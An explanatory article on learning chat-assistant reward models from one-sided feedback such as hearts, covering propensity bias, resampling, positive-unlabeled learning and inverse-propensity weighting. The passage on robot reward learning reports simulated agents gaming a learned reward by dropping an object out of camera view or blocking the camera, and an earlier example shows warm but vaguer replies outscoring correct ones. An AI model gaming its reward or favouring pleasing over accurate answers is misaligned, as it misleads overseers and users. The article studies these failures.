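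Differences between users do more harm than differences between prompts. Each user's reactions still rank responses in the right order, but a log combines many users, and those who react often count for more. Suppose half of the users react to 4% of the responses that satisfy them, and a long, friendly answer satisfies 90% of this group while a brief one satisfies 60%. The other half react to only 0.5% of the responses that satisfy them, and the long answer satisfies 40% of them while the brief one satisfies 90%. Overall, the brief answer satisfies more people, 75% against 65%, but it draws reactions from only 1.4% of users, against 1.9% for the long one. Without information about who is asking, the model learns mostly the preferences of users who react often, and it ranks responses reliably only if other users have similar preferences.

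### When the propensity depends on the response

Suppose a user thanks the assistant for help with a trip and asks whether the museum opens on Mondays. One response says only that it is closed. It satisfies 80% of users, 1% of whom react. The other is a warm farewell that mentions the opening hours only vaguely. It satisfies 60% of users, 3% of whom react.

| | Satisfied | React if satisfied | Score |
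|---|---|---|---|
| Terse correct answer | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Warm farewell | 60% | 3% | 1.8% |

The reward model wrongly ranks the farewell above the answer, and more data only reinforces the error. If the reward is the log-odds of a reaction and $\beta=0.5$, training multiplies the policy's odds of writing the farewell instead of the answer by about 5. With $\beta=0.1$, it multiplies them by about 3,700.

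In general, a less satisfying response 2 overtakes a more satisfying response 1 whenever

$$\frac{e(x,y_2)}{e(x,y_1)}>\frac{\mu(x,y_1)}{\mu(x,y_2)}.$$

In the museum example, a propensity only a third higher than the answer's would have been enough for the farewell to score as well, and its propensity was three times as high. As assistants improve, smaller differences in propensity are enough to reverse the order. If two responses satisfy 95% and 90% of users, the worse one scores higher when its propensity is just 6% higher, such as 2.12% instead of 2%. The simple method is therefore most likely to get the order wrong among good responses, which are the ones a capable policy mostly has to choose between.

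The propensity to react probably does vary this much between kinds of message. Han and colleagues found that Meta AI messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. If the average message satisfies more than half of its readers, no kind of message can satisfy twice as many, so at least part of the difference must come from a greater propensity to react.

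### What resampling changes

When approvals are very rare, developers often change the mix before training, as Meta did with its hearts. Take a log with 1,000 approvals among a million responses, or 0.1%. A developer who keeps all the approvals and a random 9,000 of the 999,000 silences gets a training set with 10% approvals. Each silence had one chance in 111 of staying in, so the ratio of approvals to silences is now 111 times what it was. This is true for every type of response as well as overall. If approvals stay with probability $k_1$ and silences with probability $k_0$, Bayes' rule gives

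$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{k_1}{k_0}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the chance of a reaction in the full log and $p'$ the chance in the training set. The factor also follows from the shares of approvals before and after, written $\tau$ and $\bar y$:

$$\frac{k_1}{k_0}=\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}=\frac{0.999}{0.001}\cdot\frac{0.1}{0.9}=111.$$

*Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) uses this factor to correct estimates of the risk of rare political events such as wars. The factor multiplies the odds, so it adds about 4.7 to the log-odds of every response, but the probabilities change by different amounts. A response that draws reactions from 0.1% of users scores 10% after resampling, and one that draws them from 1% scores 53%.

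Discarding so many silences loses little information. Wang, Zhang and Wang showed that in large samples it loses none as long as the remaining negatives far outnumber the positives, although cutting them to the same number does lose some. King and Zeng, whose data covered 303,814 pairs of countries with only 1,042 at war, suggest that it is seldom worth collecting more than two to five times as many negatives as positives.

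Resampling does not correct the false zeros. From the log of 10,000 responses, a developer could keep all 140 approvals and only 1,260 of the silences, so that approvals make up 10% of the data. About 877 of those silences, or 70%, would still come from satisfied users, the same share as in the full log. Missing reactions multiply a response's probability of approval by $e$, whereas resampling multiplies its odds of approval by a constant, here about 7.8. Reversing the effect of resampling therefore does not reverse the effect of missing reactions.

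How much resampling affects the policy depends on which version of the score serves as the reward. Consider two responses to the same prompt that draw reactions from 0.1% and 0.2% of users. With $\beta=0.1$, training raises the policy's odds of writing the second instead of the first by these factors:

| Reward | Original data | Resampled data |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of a reaction | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
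| Log-probability of a reaction | about 1,000 | about 400 |
| Probability of a reaction | 1.01 | 2.3 |

With the log-odds as the reward, resampling adds 4.7 to both scores, so the gap between them stays the same. With the probability, resampling widens the gap from 0.001 to 0.082, which has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 82. The factor varies with the responses, and the gap between responses at 1% and 2% grows by a factor of only about 17. Resampling never changes the order of the scores, so a system that keeps the best of several responses picks the same one with or without it.

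A developer who wants the reward to be a probability can subtract 4.7 from the log-odds before converting them, a step King and Zeng call prior correction. The developer can instead weight each sampled silence by the number of silences it represents. *CriteoPrivateAds* (2025), a public data set on online advertising, uses weighting for evaluation. It omits so many unclicked ads that clicks make up about 36% of the examples, and it includes a weighted loss that shows how a model would perform on real traffic.

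Even with log-odds, the cancellation depends on the model being flexible enough to fit every type of response. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2014) shows how it can fail otherwise, using an invented example in which oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for the 10% of people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. The statistical model fits a single effect of oatmeal for everyone. In the full population, most of the disease occurs among people with a family history, so the model estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4. In a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, those without a family history carry more weight, and the same model estimates a factor of 0.44, so oatmeal looks protective.

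A neural reward model is much more flexible than that, but with few approvals it also has to fit broad patterns, and resampling can change which ones it learns. King and Zeng note that weighting can outperform prior correction when the sample is large and the model has the wrong form.

### Buttons for approval and disapproval

A thumbs-down button supplies real negatives, so developers can drop the silences and train only on rated responses. The model then learns the odds of a thumbs-up among the ratings, which follow the earlier formula for a whole product, applied to a single response:

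$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\cdot\frac{e}{d}.$$

This has the same form as the resampling equation. In effect, users have resampled the data, keeping satisfied reactions at rate $e$ and dissatisfied ones at rate $d$.

Suppose again that 7,000 of 10,000 responses satisfy users and that 2% of satisfied users press thumbs-up. If 8% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the log contains 140 approvals and 240 disapprovals, a 37% approval share. If only 0.5% do, the log contains 140 approvals and 15 disapprovals, a 90% approval share, although satisfaction is still 70%.

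When $e/d$ is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels exactly with a log-odds reward, even if reactions are common. But the ratio can differ between responses. Suppose a programmer's question has two possible answers, and 2% of satisfied users press thumbs-up for either. One answer gives code that works for 70% of users. The other 30% see an error message, and 8% of them press thumbs-down. The second answer gives general advice that satisfies only half of users, but only 1% of the rest press thumbs-down. The code gets a 37% approval share and the advice gets 67%.

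King and Zeng warn of a similar problem in medical research. If researchers compare liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans, some of the differences they find will reflect who seeks care and gets the right tests. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down can likewise come from different kinds of people in different kinds of conversations.

If a developer instead keeps labeling every silence as zero, the thumbs-down button is nearly pointless, because the 240 disapprovals get the same label as 9,620 silences. The model then goes back to learning $\mu e$.

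### Why calibration and ranking disagree

Two developers can reach opposite conclusions about the same reward model if one tests its *calibration* and the other tests its ranking. A model is calibrated if the responses it scores at 70% really satisfy 70% of users. Ranking is most often measured by AUROC, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If every satisfied user has the same 2% propensity to record approval, the simple method puts responses in the right order but gives scores that are 50 times too low, so it looks hopeless to the first developer and fine to the second.

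Rescaling the scores can also correct their average without correcting their order. In the museum example, multiplying both scores by 54 gives 43% for the terse answer and 97% for the farewell. Their average is now 70%, which matches the true average satisfaction for the two, but the farewell still wrongly ranks above the terse answer.

Research on predicting clicks shows how much the choice of measure matters. *Rethinking Positional Encoding and Interaction Granularity for CTR Prediction* (2026) describes a recommendation model that predicted positive feedback 47% of the time when the true rate was 38%. Adjusting its log-odds with a fitted straight line reduced its cross-entropy on test data from 0.578 to 0.547 and left its AUC unchanged. Its cross-entropy was 0.0300 higher than a rival model's before both were adjusted, and 0.0011 higher afterwards. *Calibration-then-Calculation* (2024)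 builds a similar step into the measure itself, using part of the test data to correct the constant term in the log-odds and computing the loss on the rest.

The distinction bears on the strongest published evidence against the simple method. Wang, Yang and colleagues, who use it as a baseline for their own correction, judged reward models only by how far their scores were from the true labels. They also simulated silence by hiding approvals at random, which makes the propensity equal for all satisfying responses. An ideal model would then rank perfectly and still do badly on their measures. Suppose half of the responses satisfy, the model knows exactly which, and 10% of satisfied users react. The model scores the good responses at 0.1 and the bad ones at 0. Its $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for giving every response the average, is

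$$1-\frac{0.5\,(1-0.1)^2}{0.25}=-0.62.$$

If 90% of satisfied users react, the same calculation gives 0.98. Policies trained on the simple method's scores also did worse in tests, so the method probably had other faults besides miscalibration, but the published measures cannot separate their effects.

Ranking measures are also flawed because developers usually compute them from recorded reactions. In the museum example, a model that prefers the farewell predicts reactions better than one that prefers the correct answer, so it has the higher AUROC. Mixing prompts inflates AUROC further. Suppose users react to 4% of responses on half of the prompts and to 0.5% on the other half. A model that recognizes the two kinds of prompt but ignores the responses gets an AUROC of 0.70, though it is useless for training a policy. Han and colleagues chose AUROC because it does not depend on the proportion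 of positives, and their model reached 0.85 at predicting hearts. Some of that score may come from recognizing conversations in which people give hearts.

A better test for policy training would ask a representative group of users how satisfied they are with each of several responses to the same prompt, then check whether the model's scores put the responses in the same order, with roughly the same gaps between them. Calibration matters more when the score alone triggers a decision. For example, a customer service assistant that hands a conversation to a human whenever the predicted chance of satisfaction falls below 50% would hand over every conversation if the model's scores never exceeded 2%.

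## Learning from positive and unlabeled examples

Missing negatives are an old problem. The curators of a database of membrane proteins know thousands of proteins that belong in it and want a program to find more, but nobody has compiled a list of proteins that don't belong. If they used every other known protein as a negative example, they would mislabel the ones they are looking for. Researchers call such data *positive-unlabeled* because some positive examples are marked and everything else is an unmarked mixture of positives and negatives. A log from a one-sided channel has the same form. The positives are the responses that satisfied their users, but only those that users approved are marked. The unmarked responses include both satisfying and unsatisfying ones.

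### Dividing by a constant

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assume that marked examples are *selected completely at random*, which means that every positive example has the same chance $c$ of carrying a mark. In a reaction log, this makes the reaction propensity $e(x,y)$ equal to $c$ for every response. The chance of a recorded approval is then

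$$p(x,y)=P(s=1\mid x,y)\,P(a=1\mid s=1,x,y)=\mu(x,y)\,c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu(x,y)=\frac{p(x,y)}{c}.$$

A model that counts silence as dislike already estimates $p$, so a developer can train it as before and divide its output by $c$. If 2% of satisfied users react, $c$ is 0.02, and an output of 1.8% gives an estimated satisfaction rate of 90%.

The assumption also gives the chance that a silent user was satisfied:

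$$P(s=1\mid a=0,x,y)=\frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{p(x,y)}{1-p(x,y)}.$$

With $c=2\%$ and $p=1.4\%$, this comes to 0.70. A developer can therefore train a second model that counts that silence as two examples, a satisfied user with weight 0.70 and a dissatisfied user with weight 0.30.

Elkan and Noto tried both versions on the protein problem. They had 2,453 marked members of the database and 4,906 other records, 348 of which they had already identified by hand as members too. They compared classifiers by F1, which combines the share of true members a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Division scored 0.931 and weighting 0.942, while a classifier trained on all the true labels scored 0.947. But 88% of the members in that test were marked, whereas satisfied users of a chat assistant rarely react.

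Dividing the scores by a constant corrects their calibration but doesn't change their order. This therefore matters most for systems that act on the probability itself or use log-odds as the reward.

The scores can also rank responses correctly under a weaker assumption. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes a case in which clearer positives are more likely to be labeled. If users react more readily to the kinds of response that satisfy more people, the scores exaggerate the differences between responses but still rank them correctly.

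### Estimating the constant

To estimate $c$, Elkan and Noto set aside some of the data and average the model's output over the marked examples in it. If examples like these are always positive, then $\mu=1$ and the model's output should be $c$. In a synthetic test with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, they marked 20% of the positives and got an estimate of 0.193 from only 20 held-out marked points.

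The method works for proteins because a protein either belongs in the database or doesn't. A response can satisfy one user and disappoint the next. The average output over approved responses is then

$$c\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mu^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\mu]},$$

which is less than $c$ unless every response satisfies either everyone or no one. Suppose every response satisfies 70% of users and $c$ is 2%. The model outputs 1.4% for all of them, the estimate of $c$ is 1.4%, and the corrected satisfaction rate is 100%. If half of the responses satisfy 90% of users and the other half 50%, the estimate is 1.51% and the corrected rates are an impossible 119% and 66%.

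Elkan and Noto also considered using the highest output instead of the average. This only requires one kind of response to satisfy everyone, but it makes the estimate depend on a single extreme score, so they recommend the average.

### A loss without negative examples

Another approach is to build the correction into training. Let $\alpha$ be the class prior, here the share of all responses that satisfy their users. Write $\ell_1=-\log\sigma(r_\theta)$ for the loss when a response's label is "satisfying" and $\ell_0=-\log(1-\sigma(r_\theta))$ for the loss when its label is "unsatisfying". With complete labels, the expected loss would be

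$$R=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell_1]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{N}[\ell_0],$$

where $P$ stands for the satisfying responses and $N$ for the others. The log has no marked examples of $N$. But all responses together are a mixture of the two groups, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_0]=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell_0]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{N}[\ell_0].$$

Solving for the last term and substituting it into the first equation gives

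$$R=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell_1]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_0]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell_0].$$

The middle term computes the loss as if every response were a failure, and the last term subtracts the part of that loss due to the share $\alpha$ that were successes. If positives are selected completely at random, approved responses are a representative sample of $P$, and a developer who knows $\alpha$ can estimate every term. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that for any fixed model its average over many samples equals the true loss.

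Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, derived a version of this formula for the rate of classification errors. They found that replacing the error rate with the hinge loss, a common substitute, could misplace the boundary between the classes. The three-term version above, from a later paper by the same researchers, avoids this problem and works with cross-entropy. Given unlimited data and a fully flexible model, it gives the same answer as dividing by the true $c$.

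### When the estimate falls below zero

For cross-entropy, $\ell_1-\ell_0$ is simply $-r_\theta$, so the loss becomes

$$R=\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_0]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[r_\theta].$$

The second term has no lower limit. In a small model, raising the scores of approved responses also raises the scores of similar responses in the data, which increases the first term. A large neural network can memorize the approved responses and raise only their scores, which makes the estimated loss fall without limit.

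For example, suppose a developer has a few approved responses and a separate random sample of ten, six of which satisfied their users, so $\alpha=0.6$. Early in training, the model gives a probability of 0.7 to every satisfying response and 0.3 to the rest. Later, it has memorized the approved responses and gives them 0.99, but it gives every response in the random sample 0.05.

| | Early model | Memorizing model |
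|---|---|---|
| Approved responses as positive, times $\alpha$ | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Random sample as negative | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Approved responses as negative, times $\alpha$ | 0.72 | 2.76 |
| Unbiased estimate | 0.36 | −2.71 |
| Clamped estimate | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Loss on new responses | 0.36 | 1.82 |

The estimate for the memorizing model is −2.71, although cross-entropy cannot be negative. The model does badly on new responses because it gives 0.05 to the satisfying ones too.

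Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, traced the problem to the difference between the last two terms. It estimates $(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_N[\ell_0]$, the loss on unsatisfying responses, which cannot be below zero. They therefore clamp it:

$$\tilde R=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell_1]+\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_0]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell_0]\big).$$

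The clamp alone would not make a developer choose the better model here, since the memorizing model still has the lower clamped loss. It only removes any gain from pushing the difference further below zero. The training algorithm also counters memorization when it begins. It computes the difference for each small batch of data and, when the difference falls below zero by more than a set tolerance, takes a step that raises it.

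Kiryo and colleagues first tested this by classifying handwritten digits as even or odd, with 100 marked examples and 59,900 unlabeled ones. The unclamped version at first had a lower error on new digits than an ordinary classifier trained on 100 positives and 50 negatives, but it ended up with a higher one. The clamped version finished with the lowest error of the three. In larger tests on four data sets, with 1,000 marked examples each, the unclamped version overfitted every time and the clamped one did not. The clamped version also beat an ordinary classifier with limited true negatives on three of the four data sets.

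Recent work still builds on this estimator, including *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026), which adapts it to data where one class is much rarer than the other. Wang and colleagues also applied the clamped and unclamped versions to language models, as baselines on simulated feedback logs. Both predicted satisfaction better than counting silence as dislike did, and the clamped version did better than the unclamped one.

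### One log instead of two samples

The example used two separate samples, one of approved responses and one of responses in general. Kiryo and colleagues set up the problem the same way, and the protein test also had this form. A reaction log is a single sample in which users have marked some of the satisfying responses. If a developer removes the approved responses and treats the rest as the random sample, that sample contains too few satisfying responses, and the formula subtracts too much to correct for them.

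The remedy is to compute $\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}$ over the whole log, approvals included. Since the share of approvals in the log is $\alpha c$, the loss for a log of $n$ responses can also be written record by record, as Bekker and Davis show:

$$\hat R=\frac1n\left[\sum_{a=1}\Big(\frac1c\,\ell_1+\Big(1-\frac1c\Big)\ell_0\Big)+\sum_{a=0}\ell_0\right].$$

Each silence has a weight of 1 as a negative example. With $c=2\%$, each approval has a weight of 50 as a positive example and −49 as a negative example. In the earlier log of 140 approvals and 9,860 silences, the weights for positive examples add up to $50\times140=7{,}000$ and those for negative examples to $9{,}860-49\times140=3{,}000$, which are the true numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied users.

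When reactions are this rare, mixing up the two setups does little harm, because satisfied users account for 69.6% of the silences and 70% of the whole log. If half of all satisfied users reacted, satisfied users would account for only 54% of the silences, and a correction based on 70% would be far too large.

Rare reactions cause a different problem because each one gets a large weight. If users put a heart on 0.1% of messages and 70% of messages satisfy them, each message with a heart has a weight of 700 as a positive example and −699 as a negative one. The estimated loss then depends on small differences between very large quantities, and a model can greatly lower it by memorizing the few messages with hearts.

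### Why the log does not reveal the class prior

Both corrections need a number that the log doesn't contain. If propensities are equal, $\alpha$ and $c$ multiply to the recorded 1.4%, so knowing either gives the other. But the 140 approvals could come from 7,000 satisfied users of whom 2% react or from 1,400 of whom 10% react, and Bekker and Davis explain that telling these cases apart requires further assumptions.

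The model's scores narrow the range slightly. No response can satisfy more than 100% of its users, so $c$ must be at least as high as the highest reaction rate for any kind of response. If that rate is 1.8%, then $\alpha$ is at most $1.4/1.8$, or 78%. The log fits every value from 78% down to 1.4% equally well, and at 1.4% every silent user was dissatisfied.

A developer has to make a further assumption to settle on one value. A common one is that some recognizable kind of response satisfies everyone, in which case its reaction rate equals $c$ and the class prior is exactly 78%. If the best kind of response satisfies only 90% of users, the true class prior is 70% and the 78% estimate is too high.

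The weakest assumption on Bekker and Davis's list is that the distribution of negatives is not a mixture that includes the positive distribution. Even this assumption fails if every kind of response disappoints at least, say, 5% of its readers, because the dissatisfying responses then include a scaled-down copy of the satisfying distribution, and no amount of logged data can separate the two.

Another way to estimate the prior is to scale down the distribution of marked examples until it matches the distribution of all examples as closely as possible, and take the scale factor as the prior. Bekker and Davis note that this tends to overestimate the prior when the classes overlap. Elkan and Noto's average leads to the same error, since an estimate of $c$ that is too low makes $\alpha$ too high. A developer who relied on either method would tend to overestimate how satisfied users are.

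A survey can avoid the problem. If 500 randomly chosen users all said honestly whether a response had satisfied them, their answers would give the class prior to within about four percentage points.

### What a wrong class prior does

Suppose a developer uses a guess $\hat\alpha$ in the unbiased cross-entropy loss. The loss is lowest when

$$\sigma(r_\theta(x,y))=\frac{\hat\alpha}{\alpha}\,\mu(x,y),$$

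as long as the right-hand side is below 1. A wrong guess therefore multiplies every probability by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Where the right-hand side reaches 1 or more, the score has no best value and rises without limit.

A wrong class prior can still greatly change the gaps between log-odds rewards. For example, suppose two responses satisfy 90% and 80% of users, and the true prior is 70%. With the correct prior and $\beta=1$, training multiplies the policy's odds of writing the better response instead of the other by 2.25. With a guess of 50%, the estimated satisfaction rates become 64% and 57%, and the factor falls to 1.35. With a guess of 77%, they become 99% and 88%, and the factor rises to 13.5. For good responses, even a slight overestimate of the prior can greatly increase the optimization pressure.

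Classifiers that must answer yes or no behave differently. Du Plessis and colleagues showed that with a wrong prior, their method learns the classifier that would be best if the true prior were

$$\tilde\alpha=\frac{2\hat\alpha-\alpha}{2\hat\alpha-2\alpha+1}.$$

If the true prior is 70%, guessing 50% trains the classifier as if the prior were 50%, while guessing 90% trains it as if the prior were 79%. Guessing too high does less damage than guessing too low by the same amount. A guess of half the true prior or less makes the method useless, because training then doesn't penalize the classifier for missing a satisfying response.

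Kiryo and colleagues tested their clamped loss with priors up to 20% too low or too high. On the handwritten digits, the correct prior worked best, and priors that were too low hurt more than priors that were too high. On the other three data sets, a prior 10% too high did at least as well as the correct one, and on one of them a prior 20% too high did best. They attribute this to a higher prior activating the clamp more often, which reduces overfitting.

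### Rewards for robots

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) used the clamped loss to train reward models for simulated robots. It builds on generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier learns to tell an expert's behavior from the agent's, and the agent receives reward for behavior that the classifier labels as the expert's. As the agent improves, more of its attempts succeed, but the classifier must still label them all as negative. It can do this only by relying on irrelevant details such as the lighting. A reward model that counts silence as dislike has the same flaw, because some of the examples it is trained to label as negative are good.

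Xu and Denil treated the expert's demonstrations as labeled positive examples and the agent's own experience as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. They tested the method on a two-legged walker and on a robot arm that either lifted a toy banana or stacked one cube on another. The reward model's only input was camera images. The expert was a policy trained on the true reward, and it supplied 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking.

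All the methods came close to expert performance on walking. On lifting, the positive-unlabeled version also came close to the expert, and it learned much faster than the standard method, which did less well. On stacking, it fell short of the best possible performance but did much better than the standard method, whose classifier began to overfit after 10 million steps. The classifiers' results on expert demonstrations held out from training explain the difference. As training went on, the standard classifier classified fewer and fewer of these demonstrations as successes, while the positive-unlabeled one continued to classify all of them as successes.

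They also applied the method to a reward model trained on states with known rewards. Here a "positive" was a state similar to those in the training data, where the reward model's score could be trusted. A second classifier learned to recognize these states, and the agent received no reward in any other state.

Without this check, agents exploited the reward model. One dropped the banana but still earned a high reward because the gripper was out of the camera's view, and another blocked the camera's view of the cubes. The classifier cut off the reward in these cases, and on the lifting task the agent trained with it did about as well as one trained on the true reward. This use of unlabeled data guards against the policy moving into situations that the reward model's training data didn't cover, but it does not correct for missing dislikes.

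The results depended heavily on the class prior. On lifting, the classifier labeled nearly everything a failure when the prior was low and nearly everything a success when it was high. A prior of 0.5 worked best. Xu and Denil found this value by trial and kept it fixed, though they acknowledge that the share of successes should rise as the agent learns. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), which used the same unclamped formula for a reward model, also set the prior to 0.5 throughout.

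A chat assistant repeatedly retrained on its own logs would have the same problem. If satisfaction rose from 70% to 85% while the developer kept using the 70% figure, a response that satisfied 85% of users would score only 70%. The robot experiments were also easier because the demonstrations came from an expert that had learned the task, and an image usually shows whether the arm is holding the banana. A log of hearts contains only the successes that users chose to mark, and the text of a response may not show whether it satisfied anyone.

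### A few unrepresentative dislikes

Many products do have a thumbs-down button, and even a small number of true negatives can be valuable. Kiryo and colleagues cite a comparison of error bounds for models of limited flexibility. With the same $n_P$ marked positives in both cases, adding $n_U$ unlabeled examples is likely to work better than adding $n_N$ true negatives when

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_P}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_U}}<\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{n_N}}.$$

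With 1,000 approvals and a class prior of 70%, about 170 dislikes would be roughly as useful as a log of a million responses, but only if they were a fair sample of everything users disliked.

Thumbs-down clicks are unlikely to be a fair sample. Programmers who see an error message may press the button much more often than those who receive vague advice. Hsieh, Niu and Sugiyama (2018), in *Classification from Positive, Unlabeled and Biased Negative Data*, developed a method for this situation. It divides all responses into three groups: satisfying ones, with share $\alpha$; unsatisfying ones of the kinds that users mark, with share $\rho$; and the remaining unsatisfying ones. The loss is

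$$R=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell_1]+\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{B}[\ell_0]+(1-\alpha-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}[\ell_0],$$

where $B$ is the second group. Approvals provide an estimate of the first term and thumbs-down clicks an estimate of the second.

The third group has no marked examples, so the method finds it by elimination. A first classifier is trained with the clamped loss, using both approvals and dislikes as positives. It estimates the probability $m$ that a response belongs to either of the first two groups. In the second step, an unmarked response counts as a negative with weight $1-m$. Where $m$ is high, the method replaces unmarked responses with reweighted marked ones, because flexible models tend to classify even lightly weighted negatives as negative.

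Hsieh and colleagues tested this on small photographs, with cats, deer, dogs and horses as the positives and other animals and vehicles as the negatives. Without labeled negatives, Kiryo and colleagues' method misclassified 23.8% of the test images and the new method misclassified 21.1%. Adding labeled birds and frogs reduced the new method's error rate to 18.8%, while adding labeled cars and trucks reduced it only to 20.2%. Birds and frogs are easier to confuse with the mammals, so labels for them were more useful. In chat, dislikes of answers that look good but contain a mistake should likewise help more than dislikes of obvious nonsense.

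Treating the marked negatives as representative worked less well. On a collection of newsgroup posts, it gave an error rate of 14.4% to 14.7%, about the same as using no negatives, while the new method reduced the rate to between 12.2% and 13.1%.

The new method requires the developer to know $\rho$ as well as $\alpha$, but the developer can't calculate $\rho$ from the number of thumbs-down clicks alone. Out of 10,000 responses, the 240 with a thumbs-down might represent 1,000 failures of similar kinds, while another 2,000 failures are of kinds that nobody marks. In that case $\rho$ is 10%, although only 2.4% of responses have a thumbs-down.

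The method also allows for unrepresentative dislikes but still assumes approvals are representative. If people seldom react to comforting messages, even when pleased with them, these messages resemble neither the approved responses nor the disliked ones. The first classifier gives them a low $m$, and the second step counts them as failures. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing methods for unrepresentative positives either need an estimate of each example's propensity or make overly restrictive assumptions about which positives get marked.

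## Correcting for which responses get a reaction

Uneven reactions were a problem for recommender systems long before chat assistants. A music service records which songs its listeners play, but it can't treat the rest as disliked, because most listeners never came across them. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, assume that a user clicks an item when the service has shown it to her and it is relevant to her. The chance of a click is then the chance of exposure times the chance of relevance, which has the same form as the equation for approvals. In a chat assistant, the user's readiness to react takes the place of exposure.

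### Early methods for clicks

Hu, Koren and Volinsky published the classic method in 2008. It labels unclicked items 0 but gives clicks more weight, on the reasoning that a click is firmer evidence than the lack of one. In the simplest version every click has the same weight $w$. If a share $p$ of users click an item, the score with the lowest loss is

$$\frac{wp}{wp+1-p},$$

so the weight multiplies the odds of a click by $w$. Resampling does the same thing, and like resampling it leaves the order of the scores alone. A good song that few people come across still scores below a worse one that everybody hears.

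Rendle and colleagues proposed a pairwise method in 2009. Their model learns that an item the user clicked should score higher than one she didn't, with the same formula as the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose a user clicks two items with chances $p_1$ and $p_2$. Among the occasions when she clicks only one of them, the odds that it is the first are

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}.$$

The gap between the two scores therefore converges to the difference between the two responses' log-odds of a click. The simple method learns the same difference, so a pairwise model would still score the warm farewell (1.8% reactions) higher than the correct answer about the museum (0.8%).

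A later method, exposure matrix factorization, estimates the probability that the user saw each item she didn't click, and weights the item by that probability. If the estimates are right, the expected loss for each item is the ideal loss multiplied by the probability of exposure. A perfectly flexible model would then get every item right, but a less flexible one fits the items that most people see more closely than the rest. Saito and colleagues criticize the method for its poor predictions on rare items.

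### Counting each reaction by its rarity

If only one person in ten from some group answers a survey, a statistician can count each answer ten times. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) brought this idea, inverse-propensity weighting, to recommender systems, and Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel soon applied it to search engines, where people look at the top results more than the lower ones. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) explains that if a rating has probability $q$ of appearing in the data, counting it $1/q$ times when it appears makes it count once on average.

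This correction works directly when there are two buttons. In the earlier log of 10,000 responses, 2% of satisfied users pressed thumbs-up and 8% of dissatisfied users pressed thumbs-down. Weighting each of the 140 approvals by 50 (1/0.02) and each of the 240 disapprovals by 12.5 (1/0.08) recovers the 7,000 satisfied and 3,000 dissatisfied users.

On a one-sided channel a dissatisfied user has no chance of appearing as such, and no weight can bring back a group with no members in the data. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, get around this with negative weights. An approval with propensity $e$ stands for $1/e$ satisfied users. One of them reacted, and the other $1/e-1$ are sitting among the silences, where the simple method counts them as negatives. The correction counts the approval $1/e$ times as a positive and takes away $1/e-1$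 negatives:

$$\hat R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{a_i}{e_i}\,\ell_1+\Big(1-\frac{a_i}{e_i}\Big)\ell_0\right].$$

This is the earlier formula for a single log, with each response's own propensity $e_i$ in place of the constant $c$. The proof that it is unbiased takes one line. The average value of $a_i$ is $\mu_i e_i$, so the average of $a_i/e_i$ is $\mu_i$, and the expected loss becomes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\mu_i\,\ell_1+(1-\mu_i)\,\ell_0\big],$$

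which is the loss with complete labels. Saito and colleagues derived the same formula for clicks.

Suppose 10,000 people receive each of the two museum answers. The terse one gets 80 approvals at a propensity of 1%, so each approval counts 100 times and the estimate is 8,000 satisfied users. The one with the farewell gets 180 approvals at a propensity of 3%, so each counts about 33 times and the estimate is 6,000. Both estimates are now correct, and they rank the two answers in the right order.

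### The price in variance

Saito and colleagues also worked out how much the corrected loss varies by chance. Each record contributes a variance of

$$\mu_i\Big(\frac1{e_i}-\mu_i\Big)(\ell_1-\ell_0)^2,$$

which grows as the propensity shrinks. At a propensity of 0.001, one heart has a weight of 1,000. If 70% of 10,000 messages satisfy their readers, the log will contain about seven hearts, and one heart more or less moves the estimated satisfaction rate by 10 percentage points. The standard error is 26 points. Bringing it down to 2 points would take about 1.7 million messages, whereas 525 honest answers would do the same job.

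The usual remedy is *clipping*, which sets a minimum propensity and therefore a maximum weight. With a minimum of 0.01, a heart on those messages counts 100 times instead of 1,000. The standard error falls to 2.6 points, but the estimate is 7% when the true value is 70%. Clipping also gives the same weight to all responses with propensities below the minimum, so the model ranks them against each other as if silence were counted as dislike.

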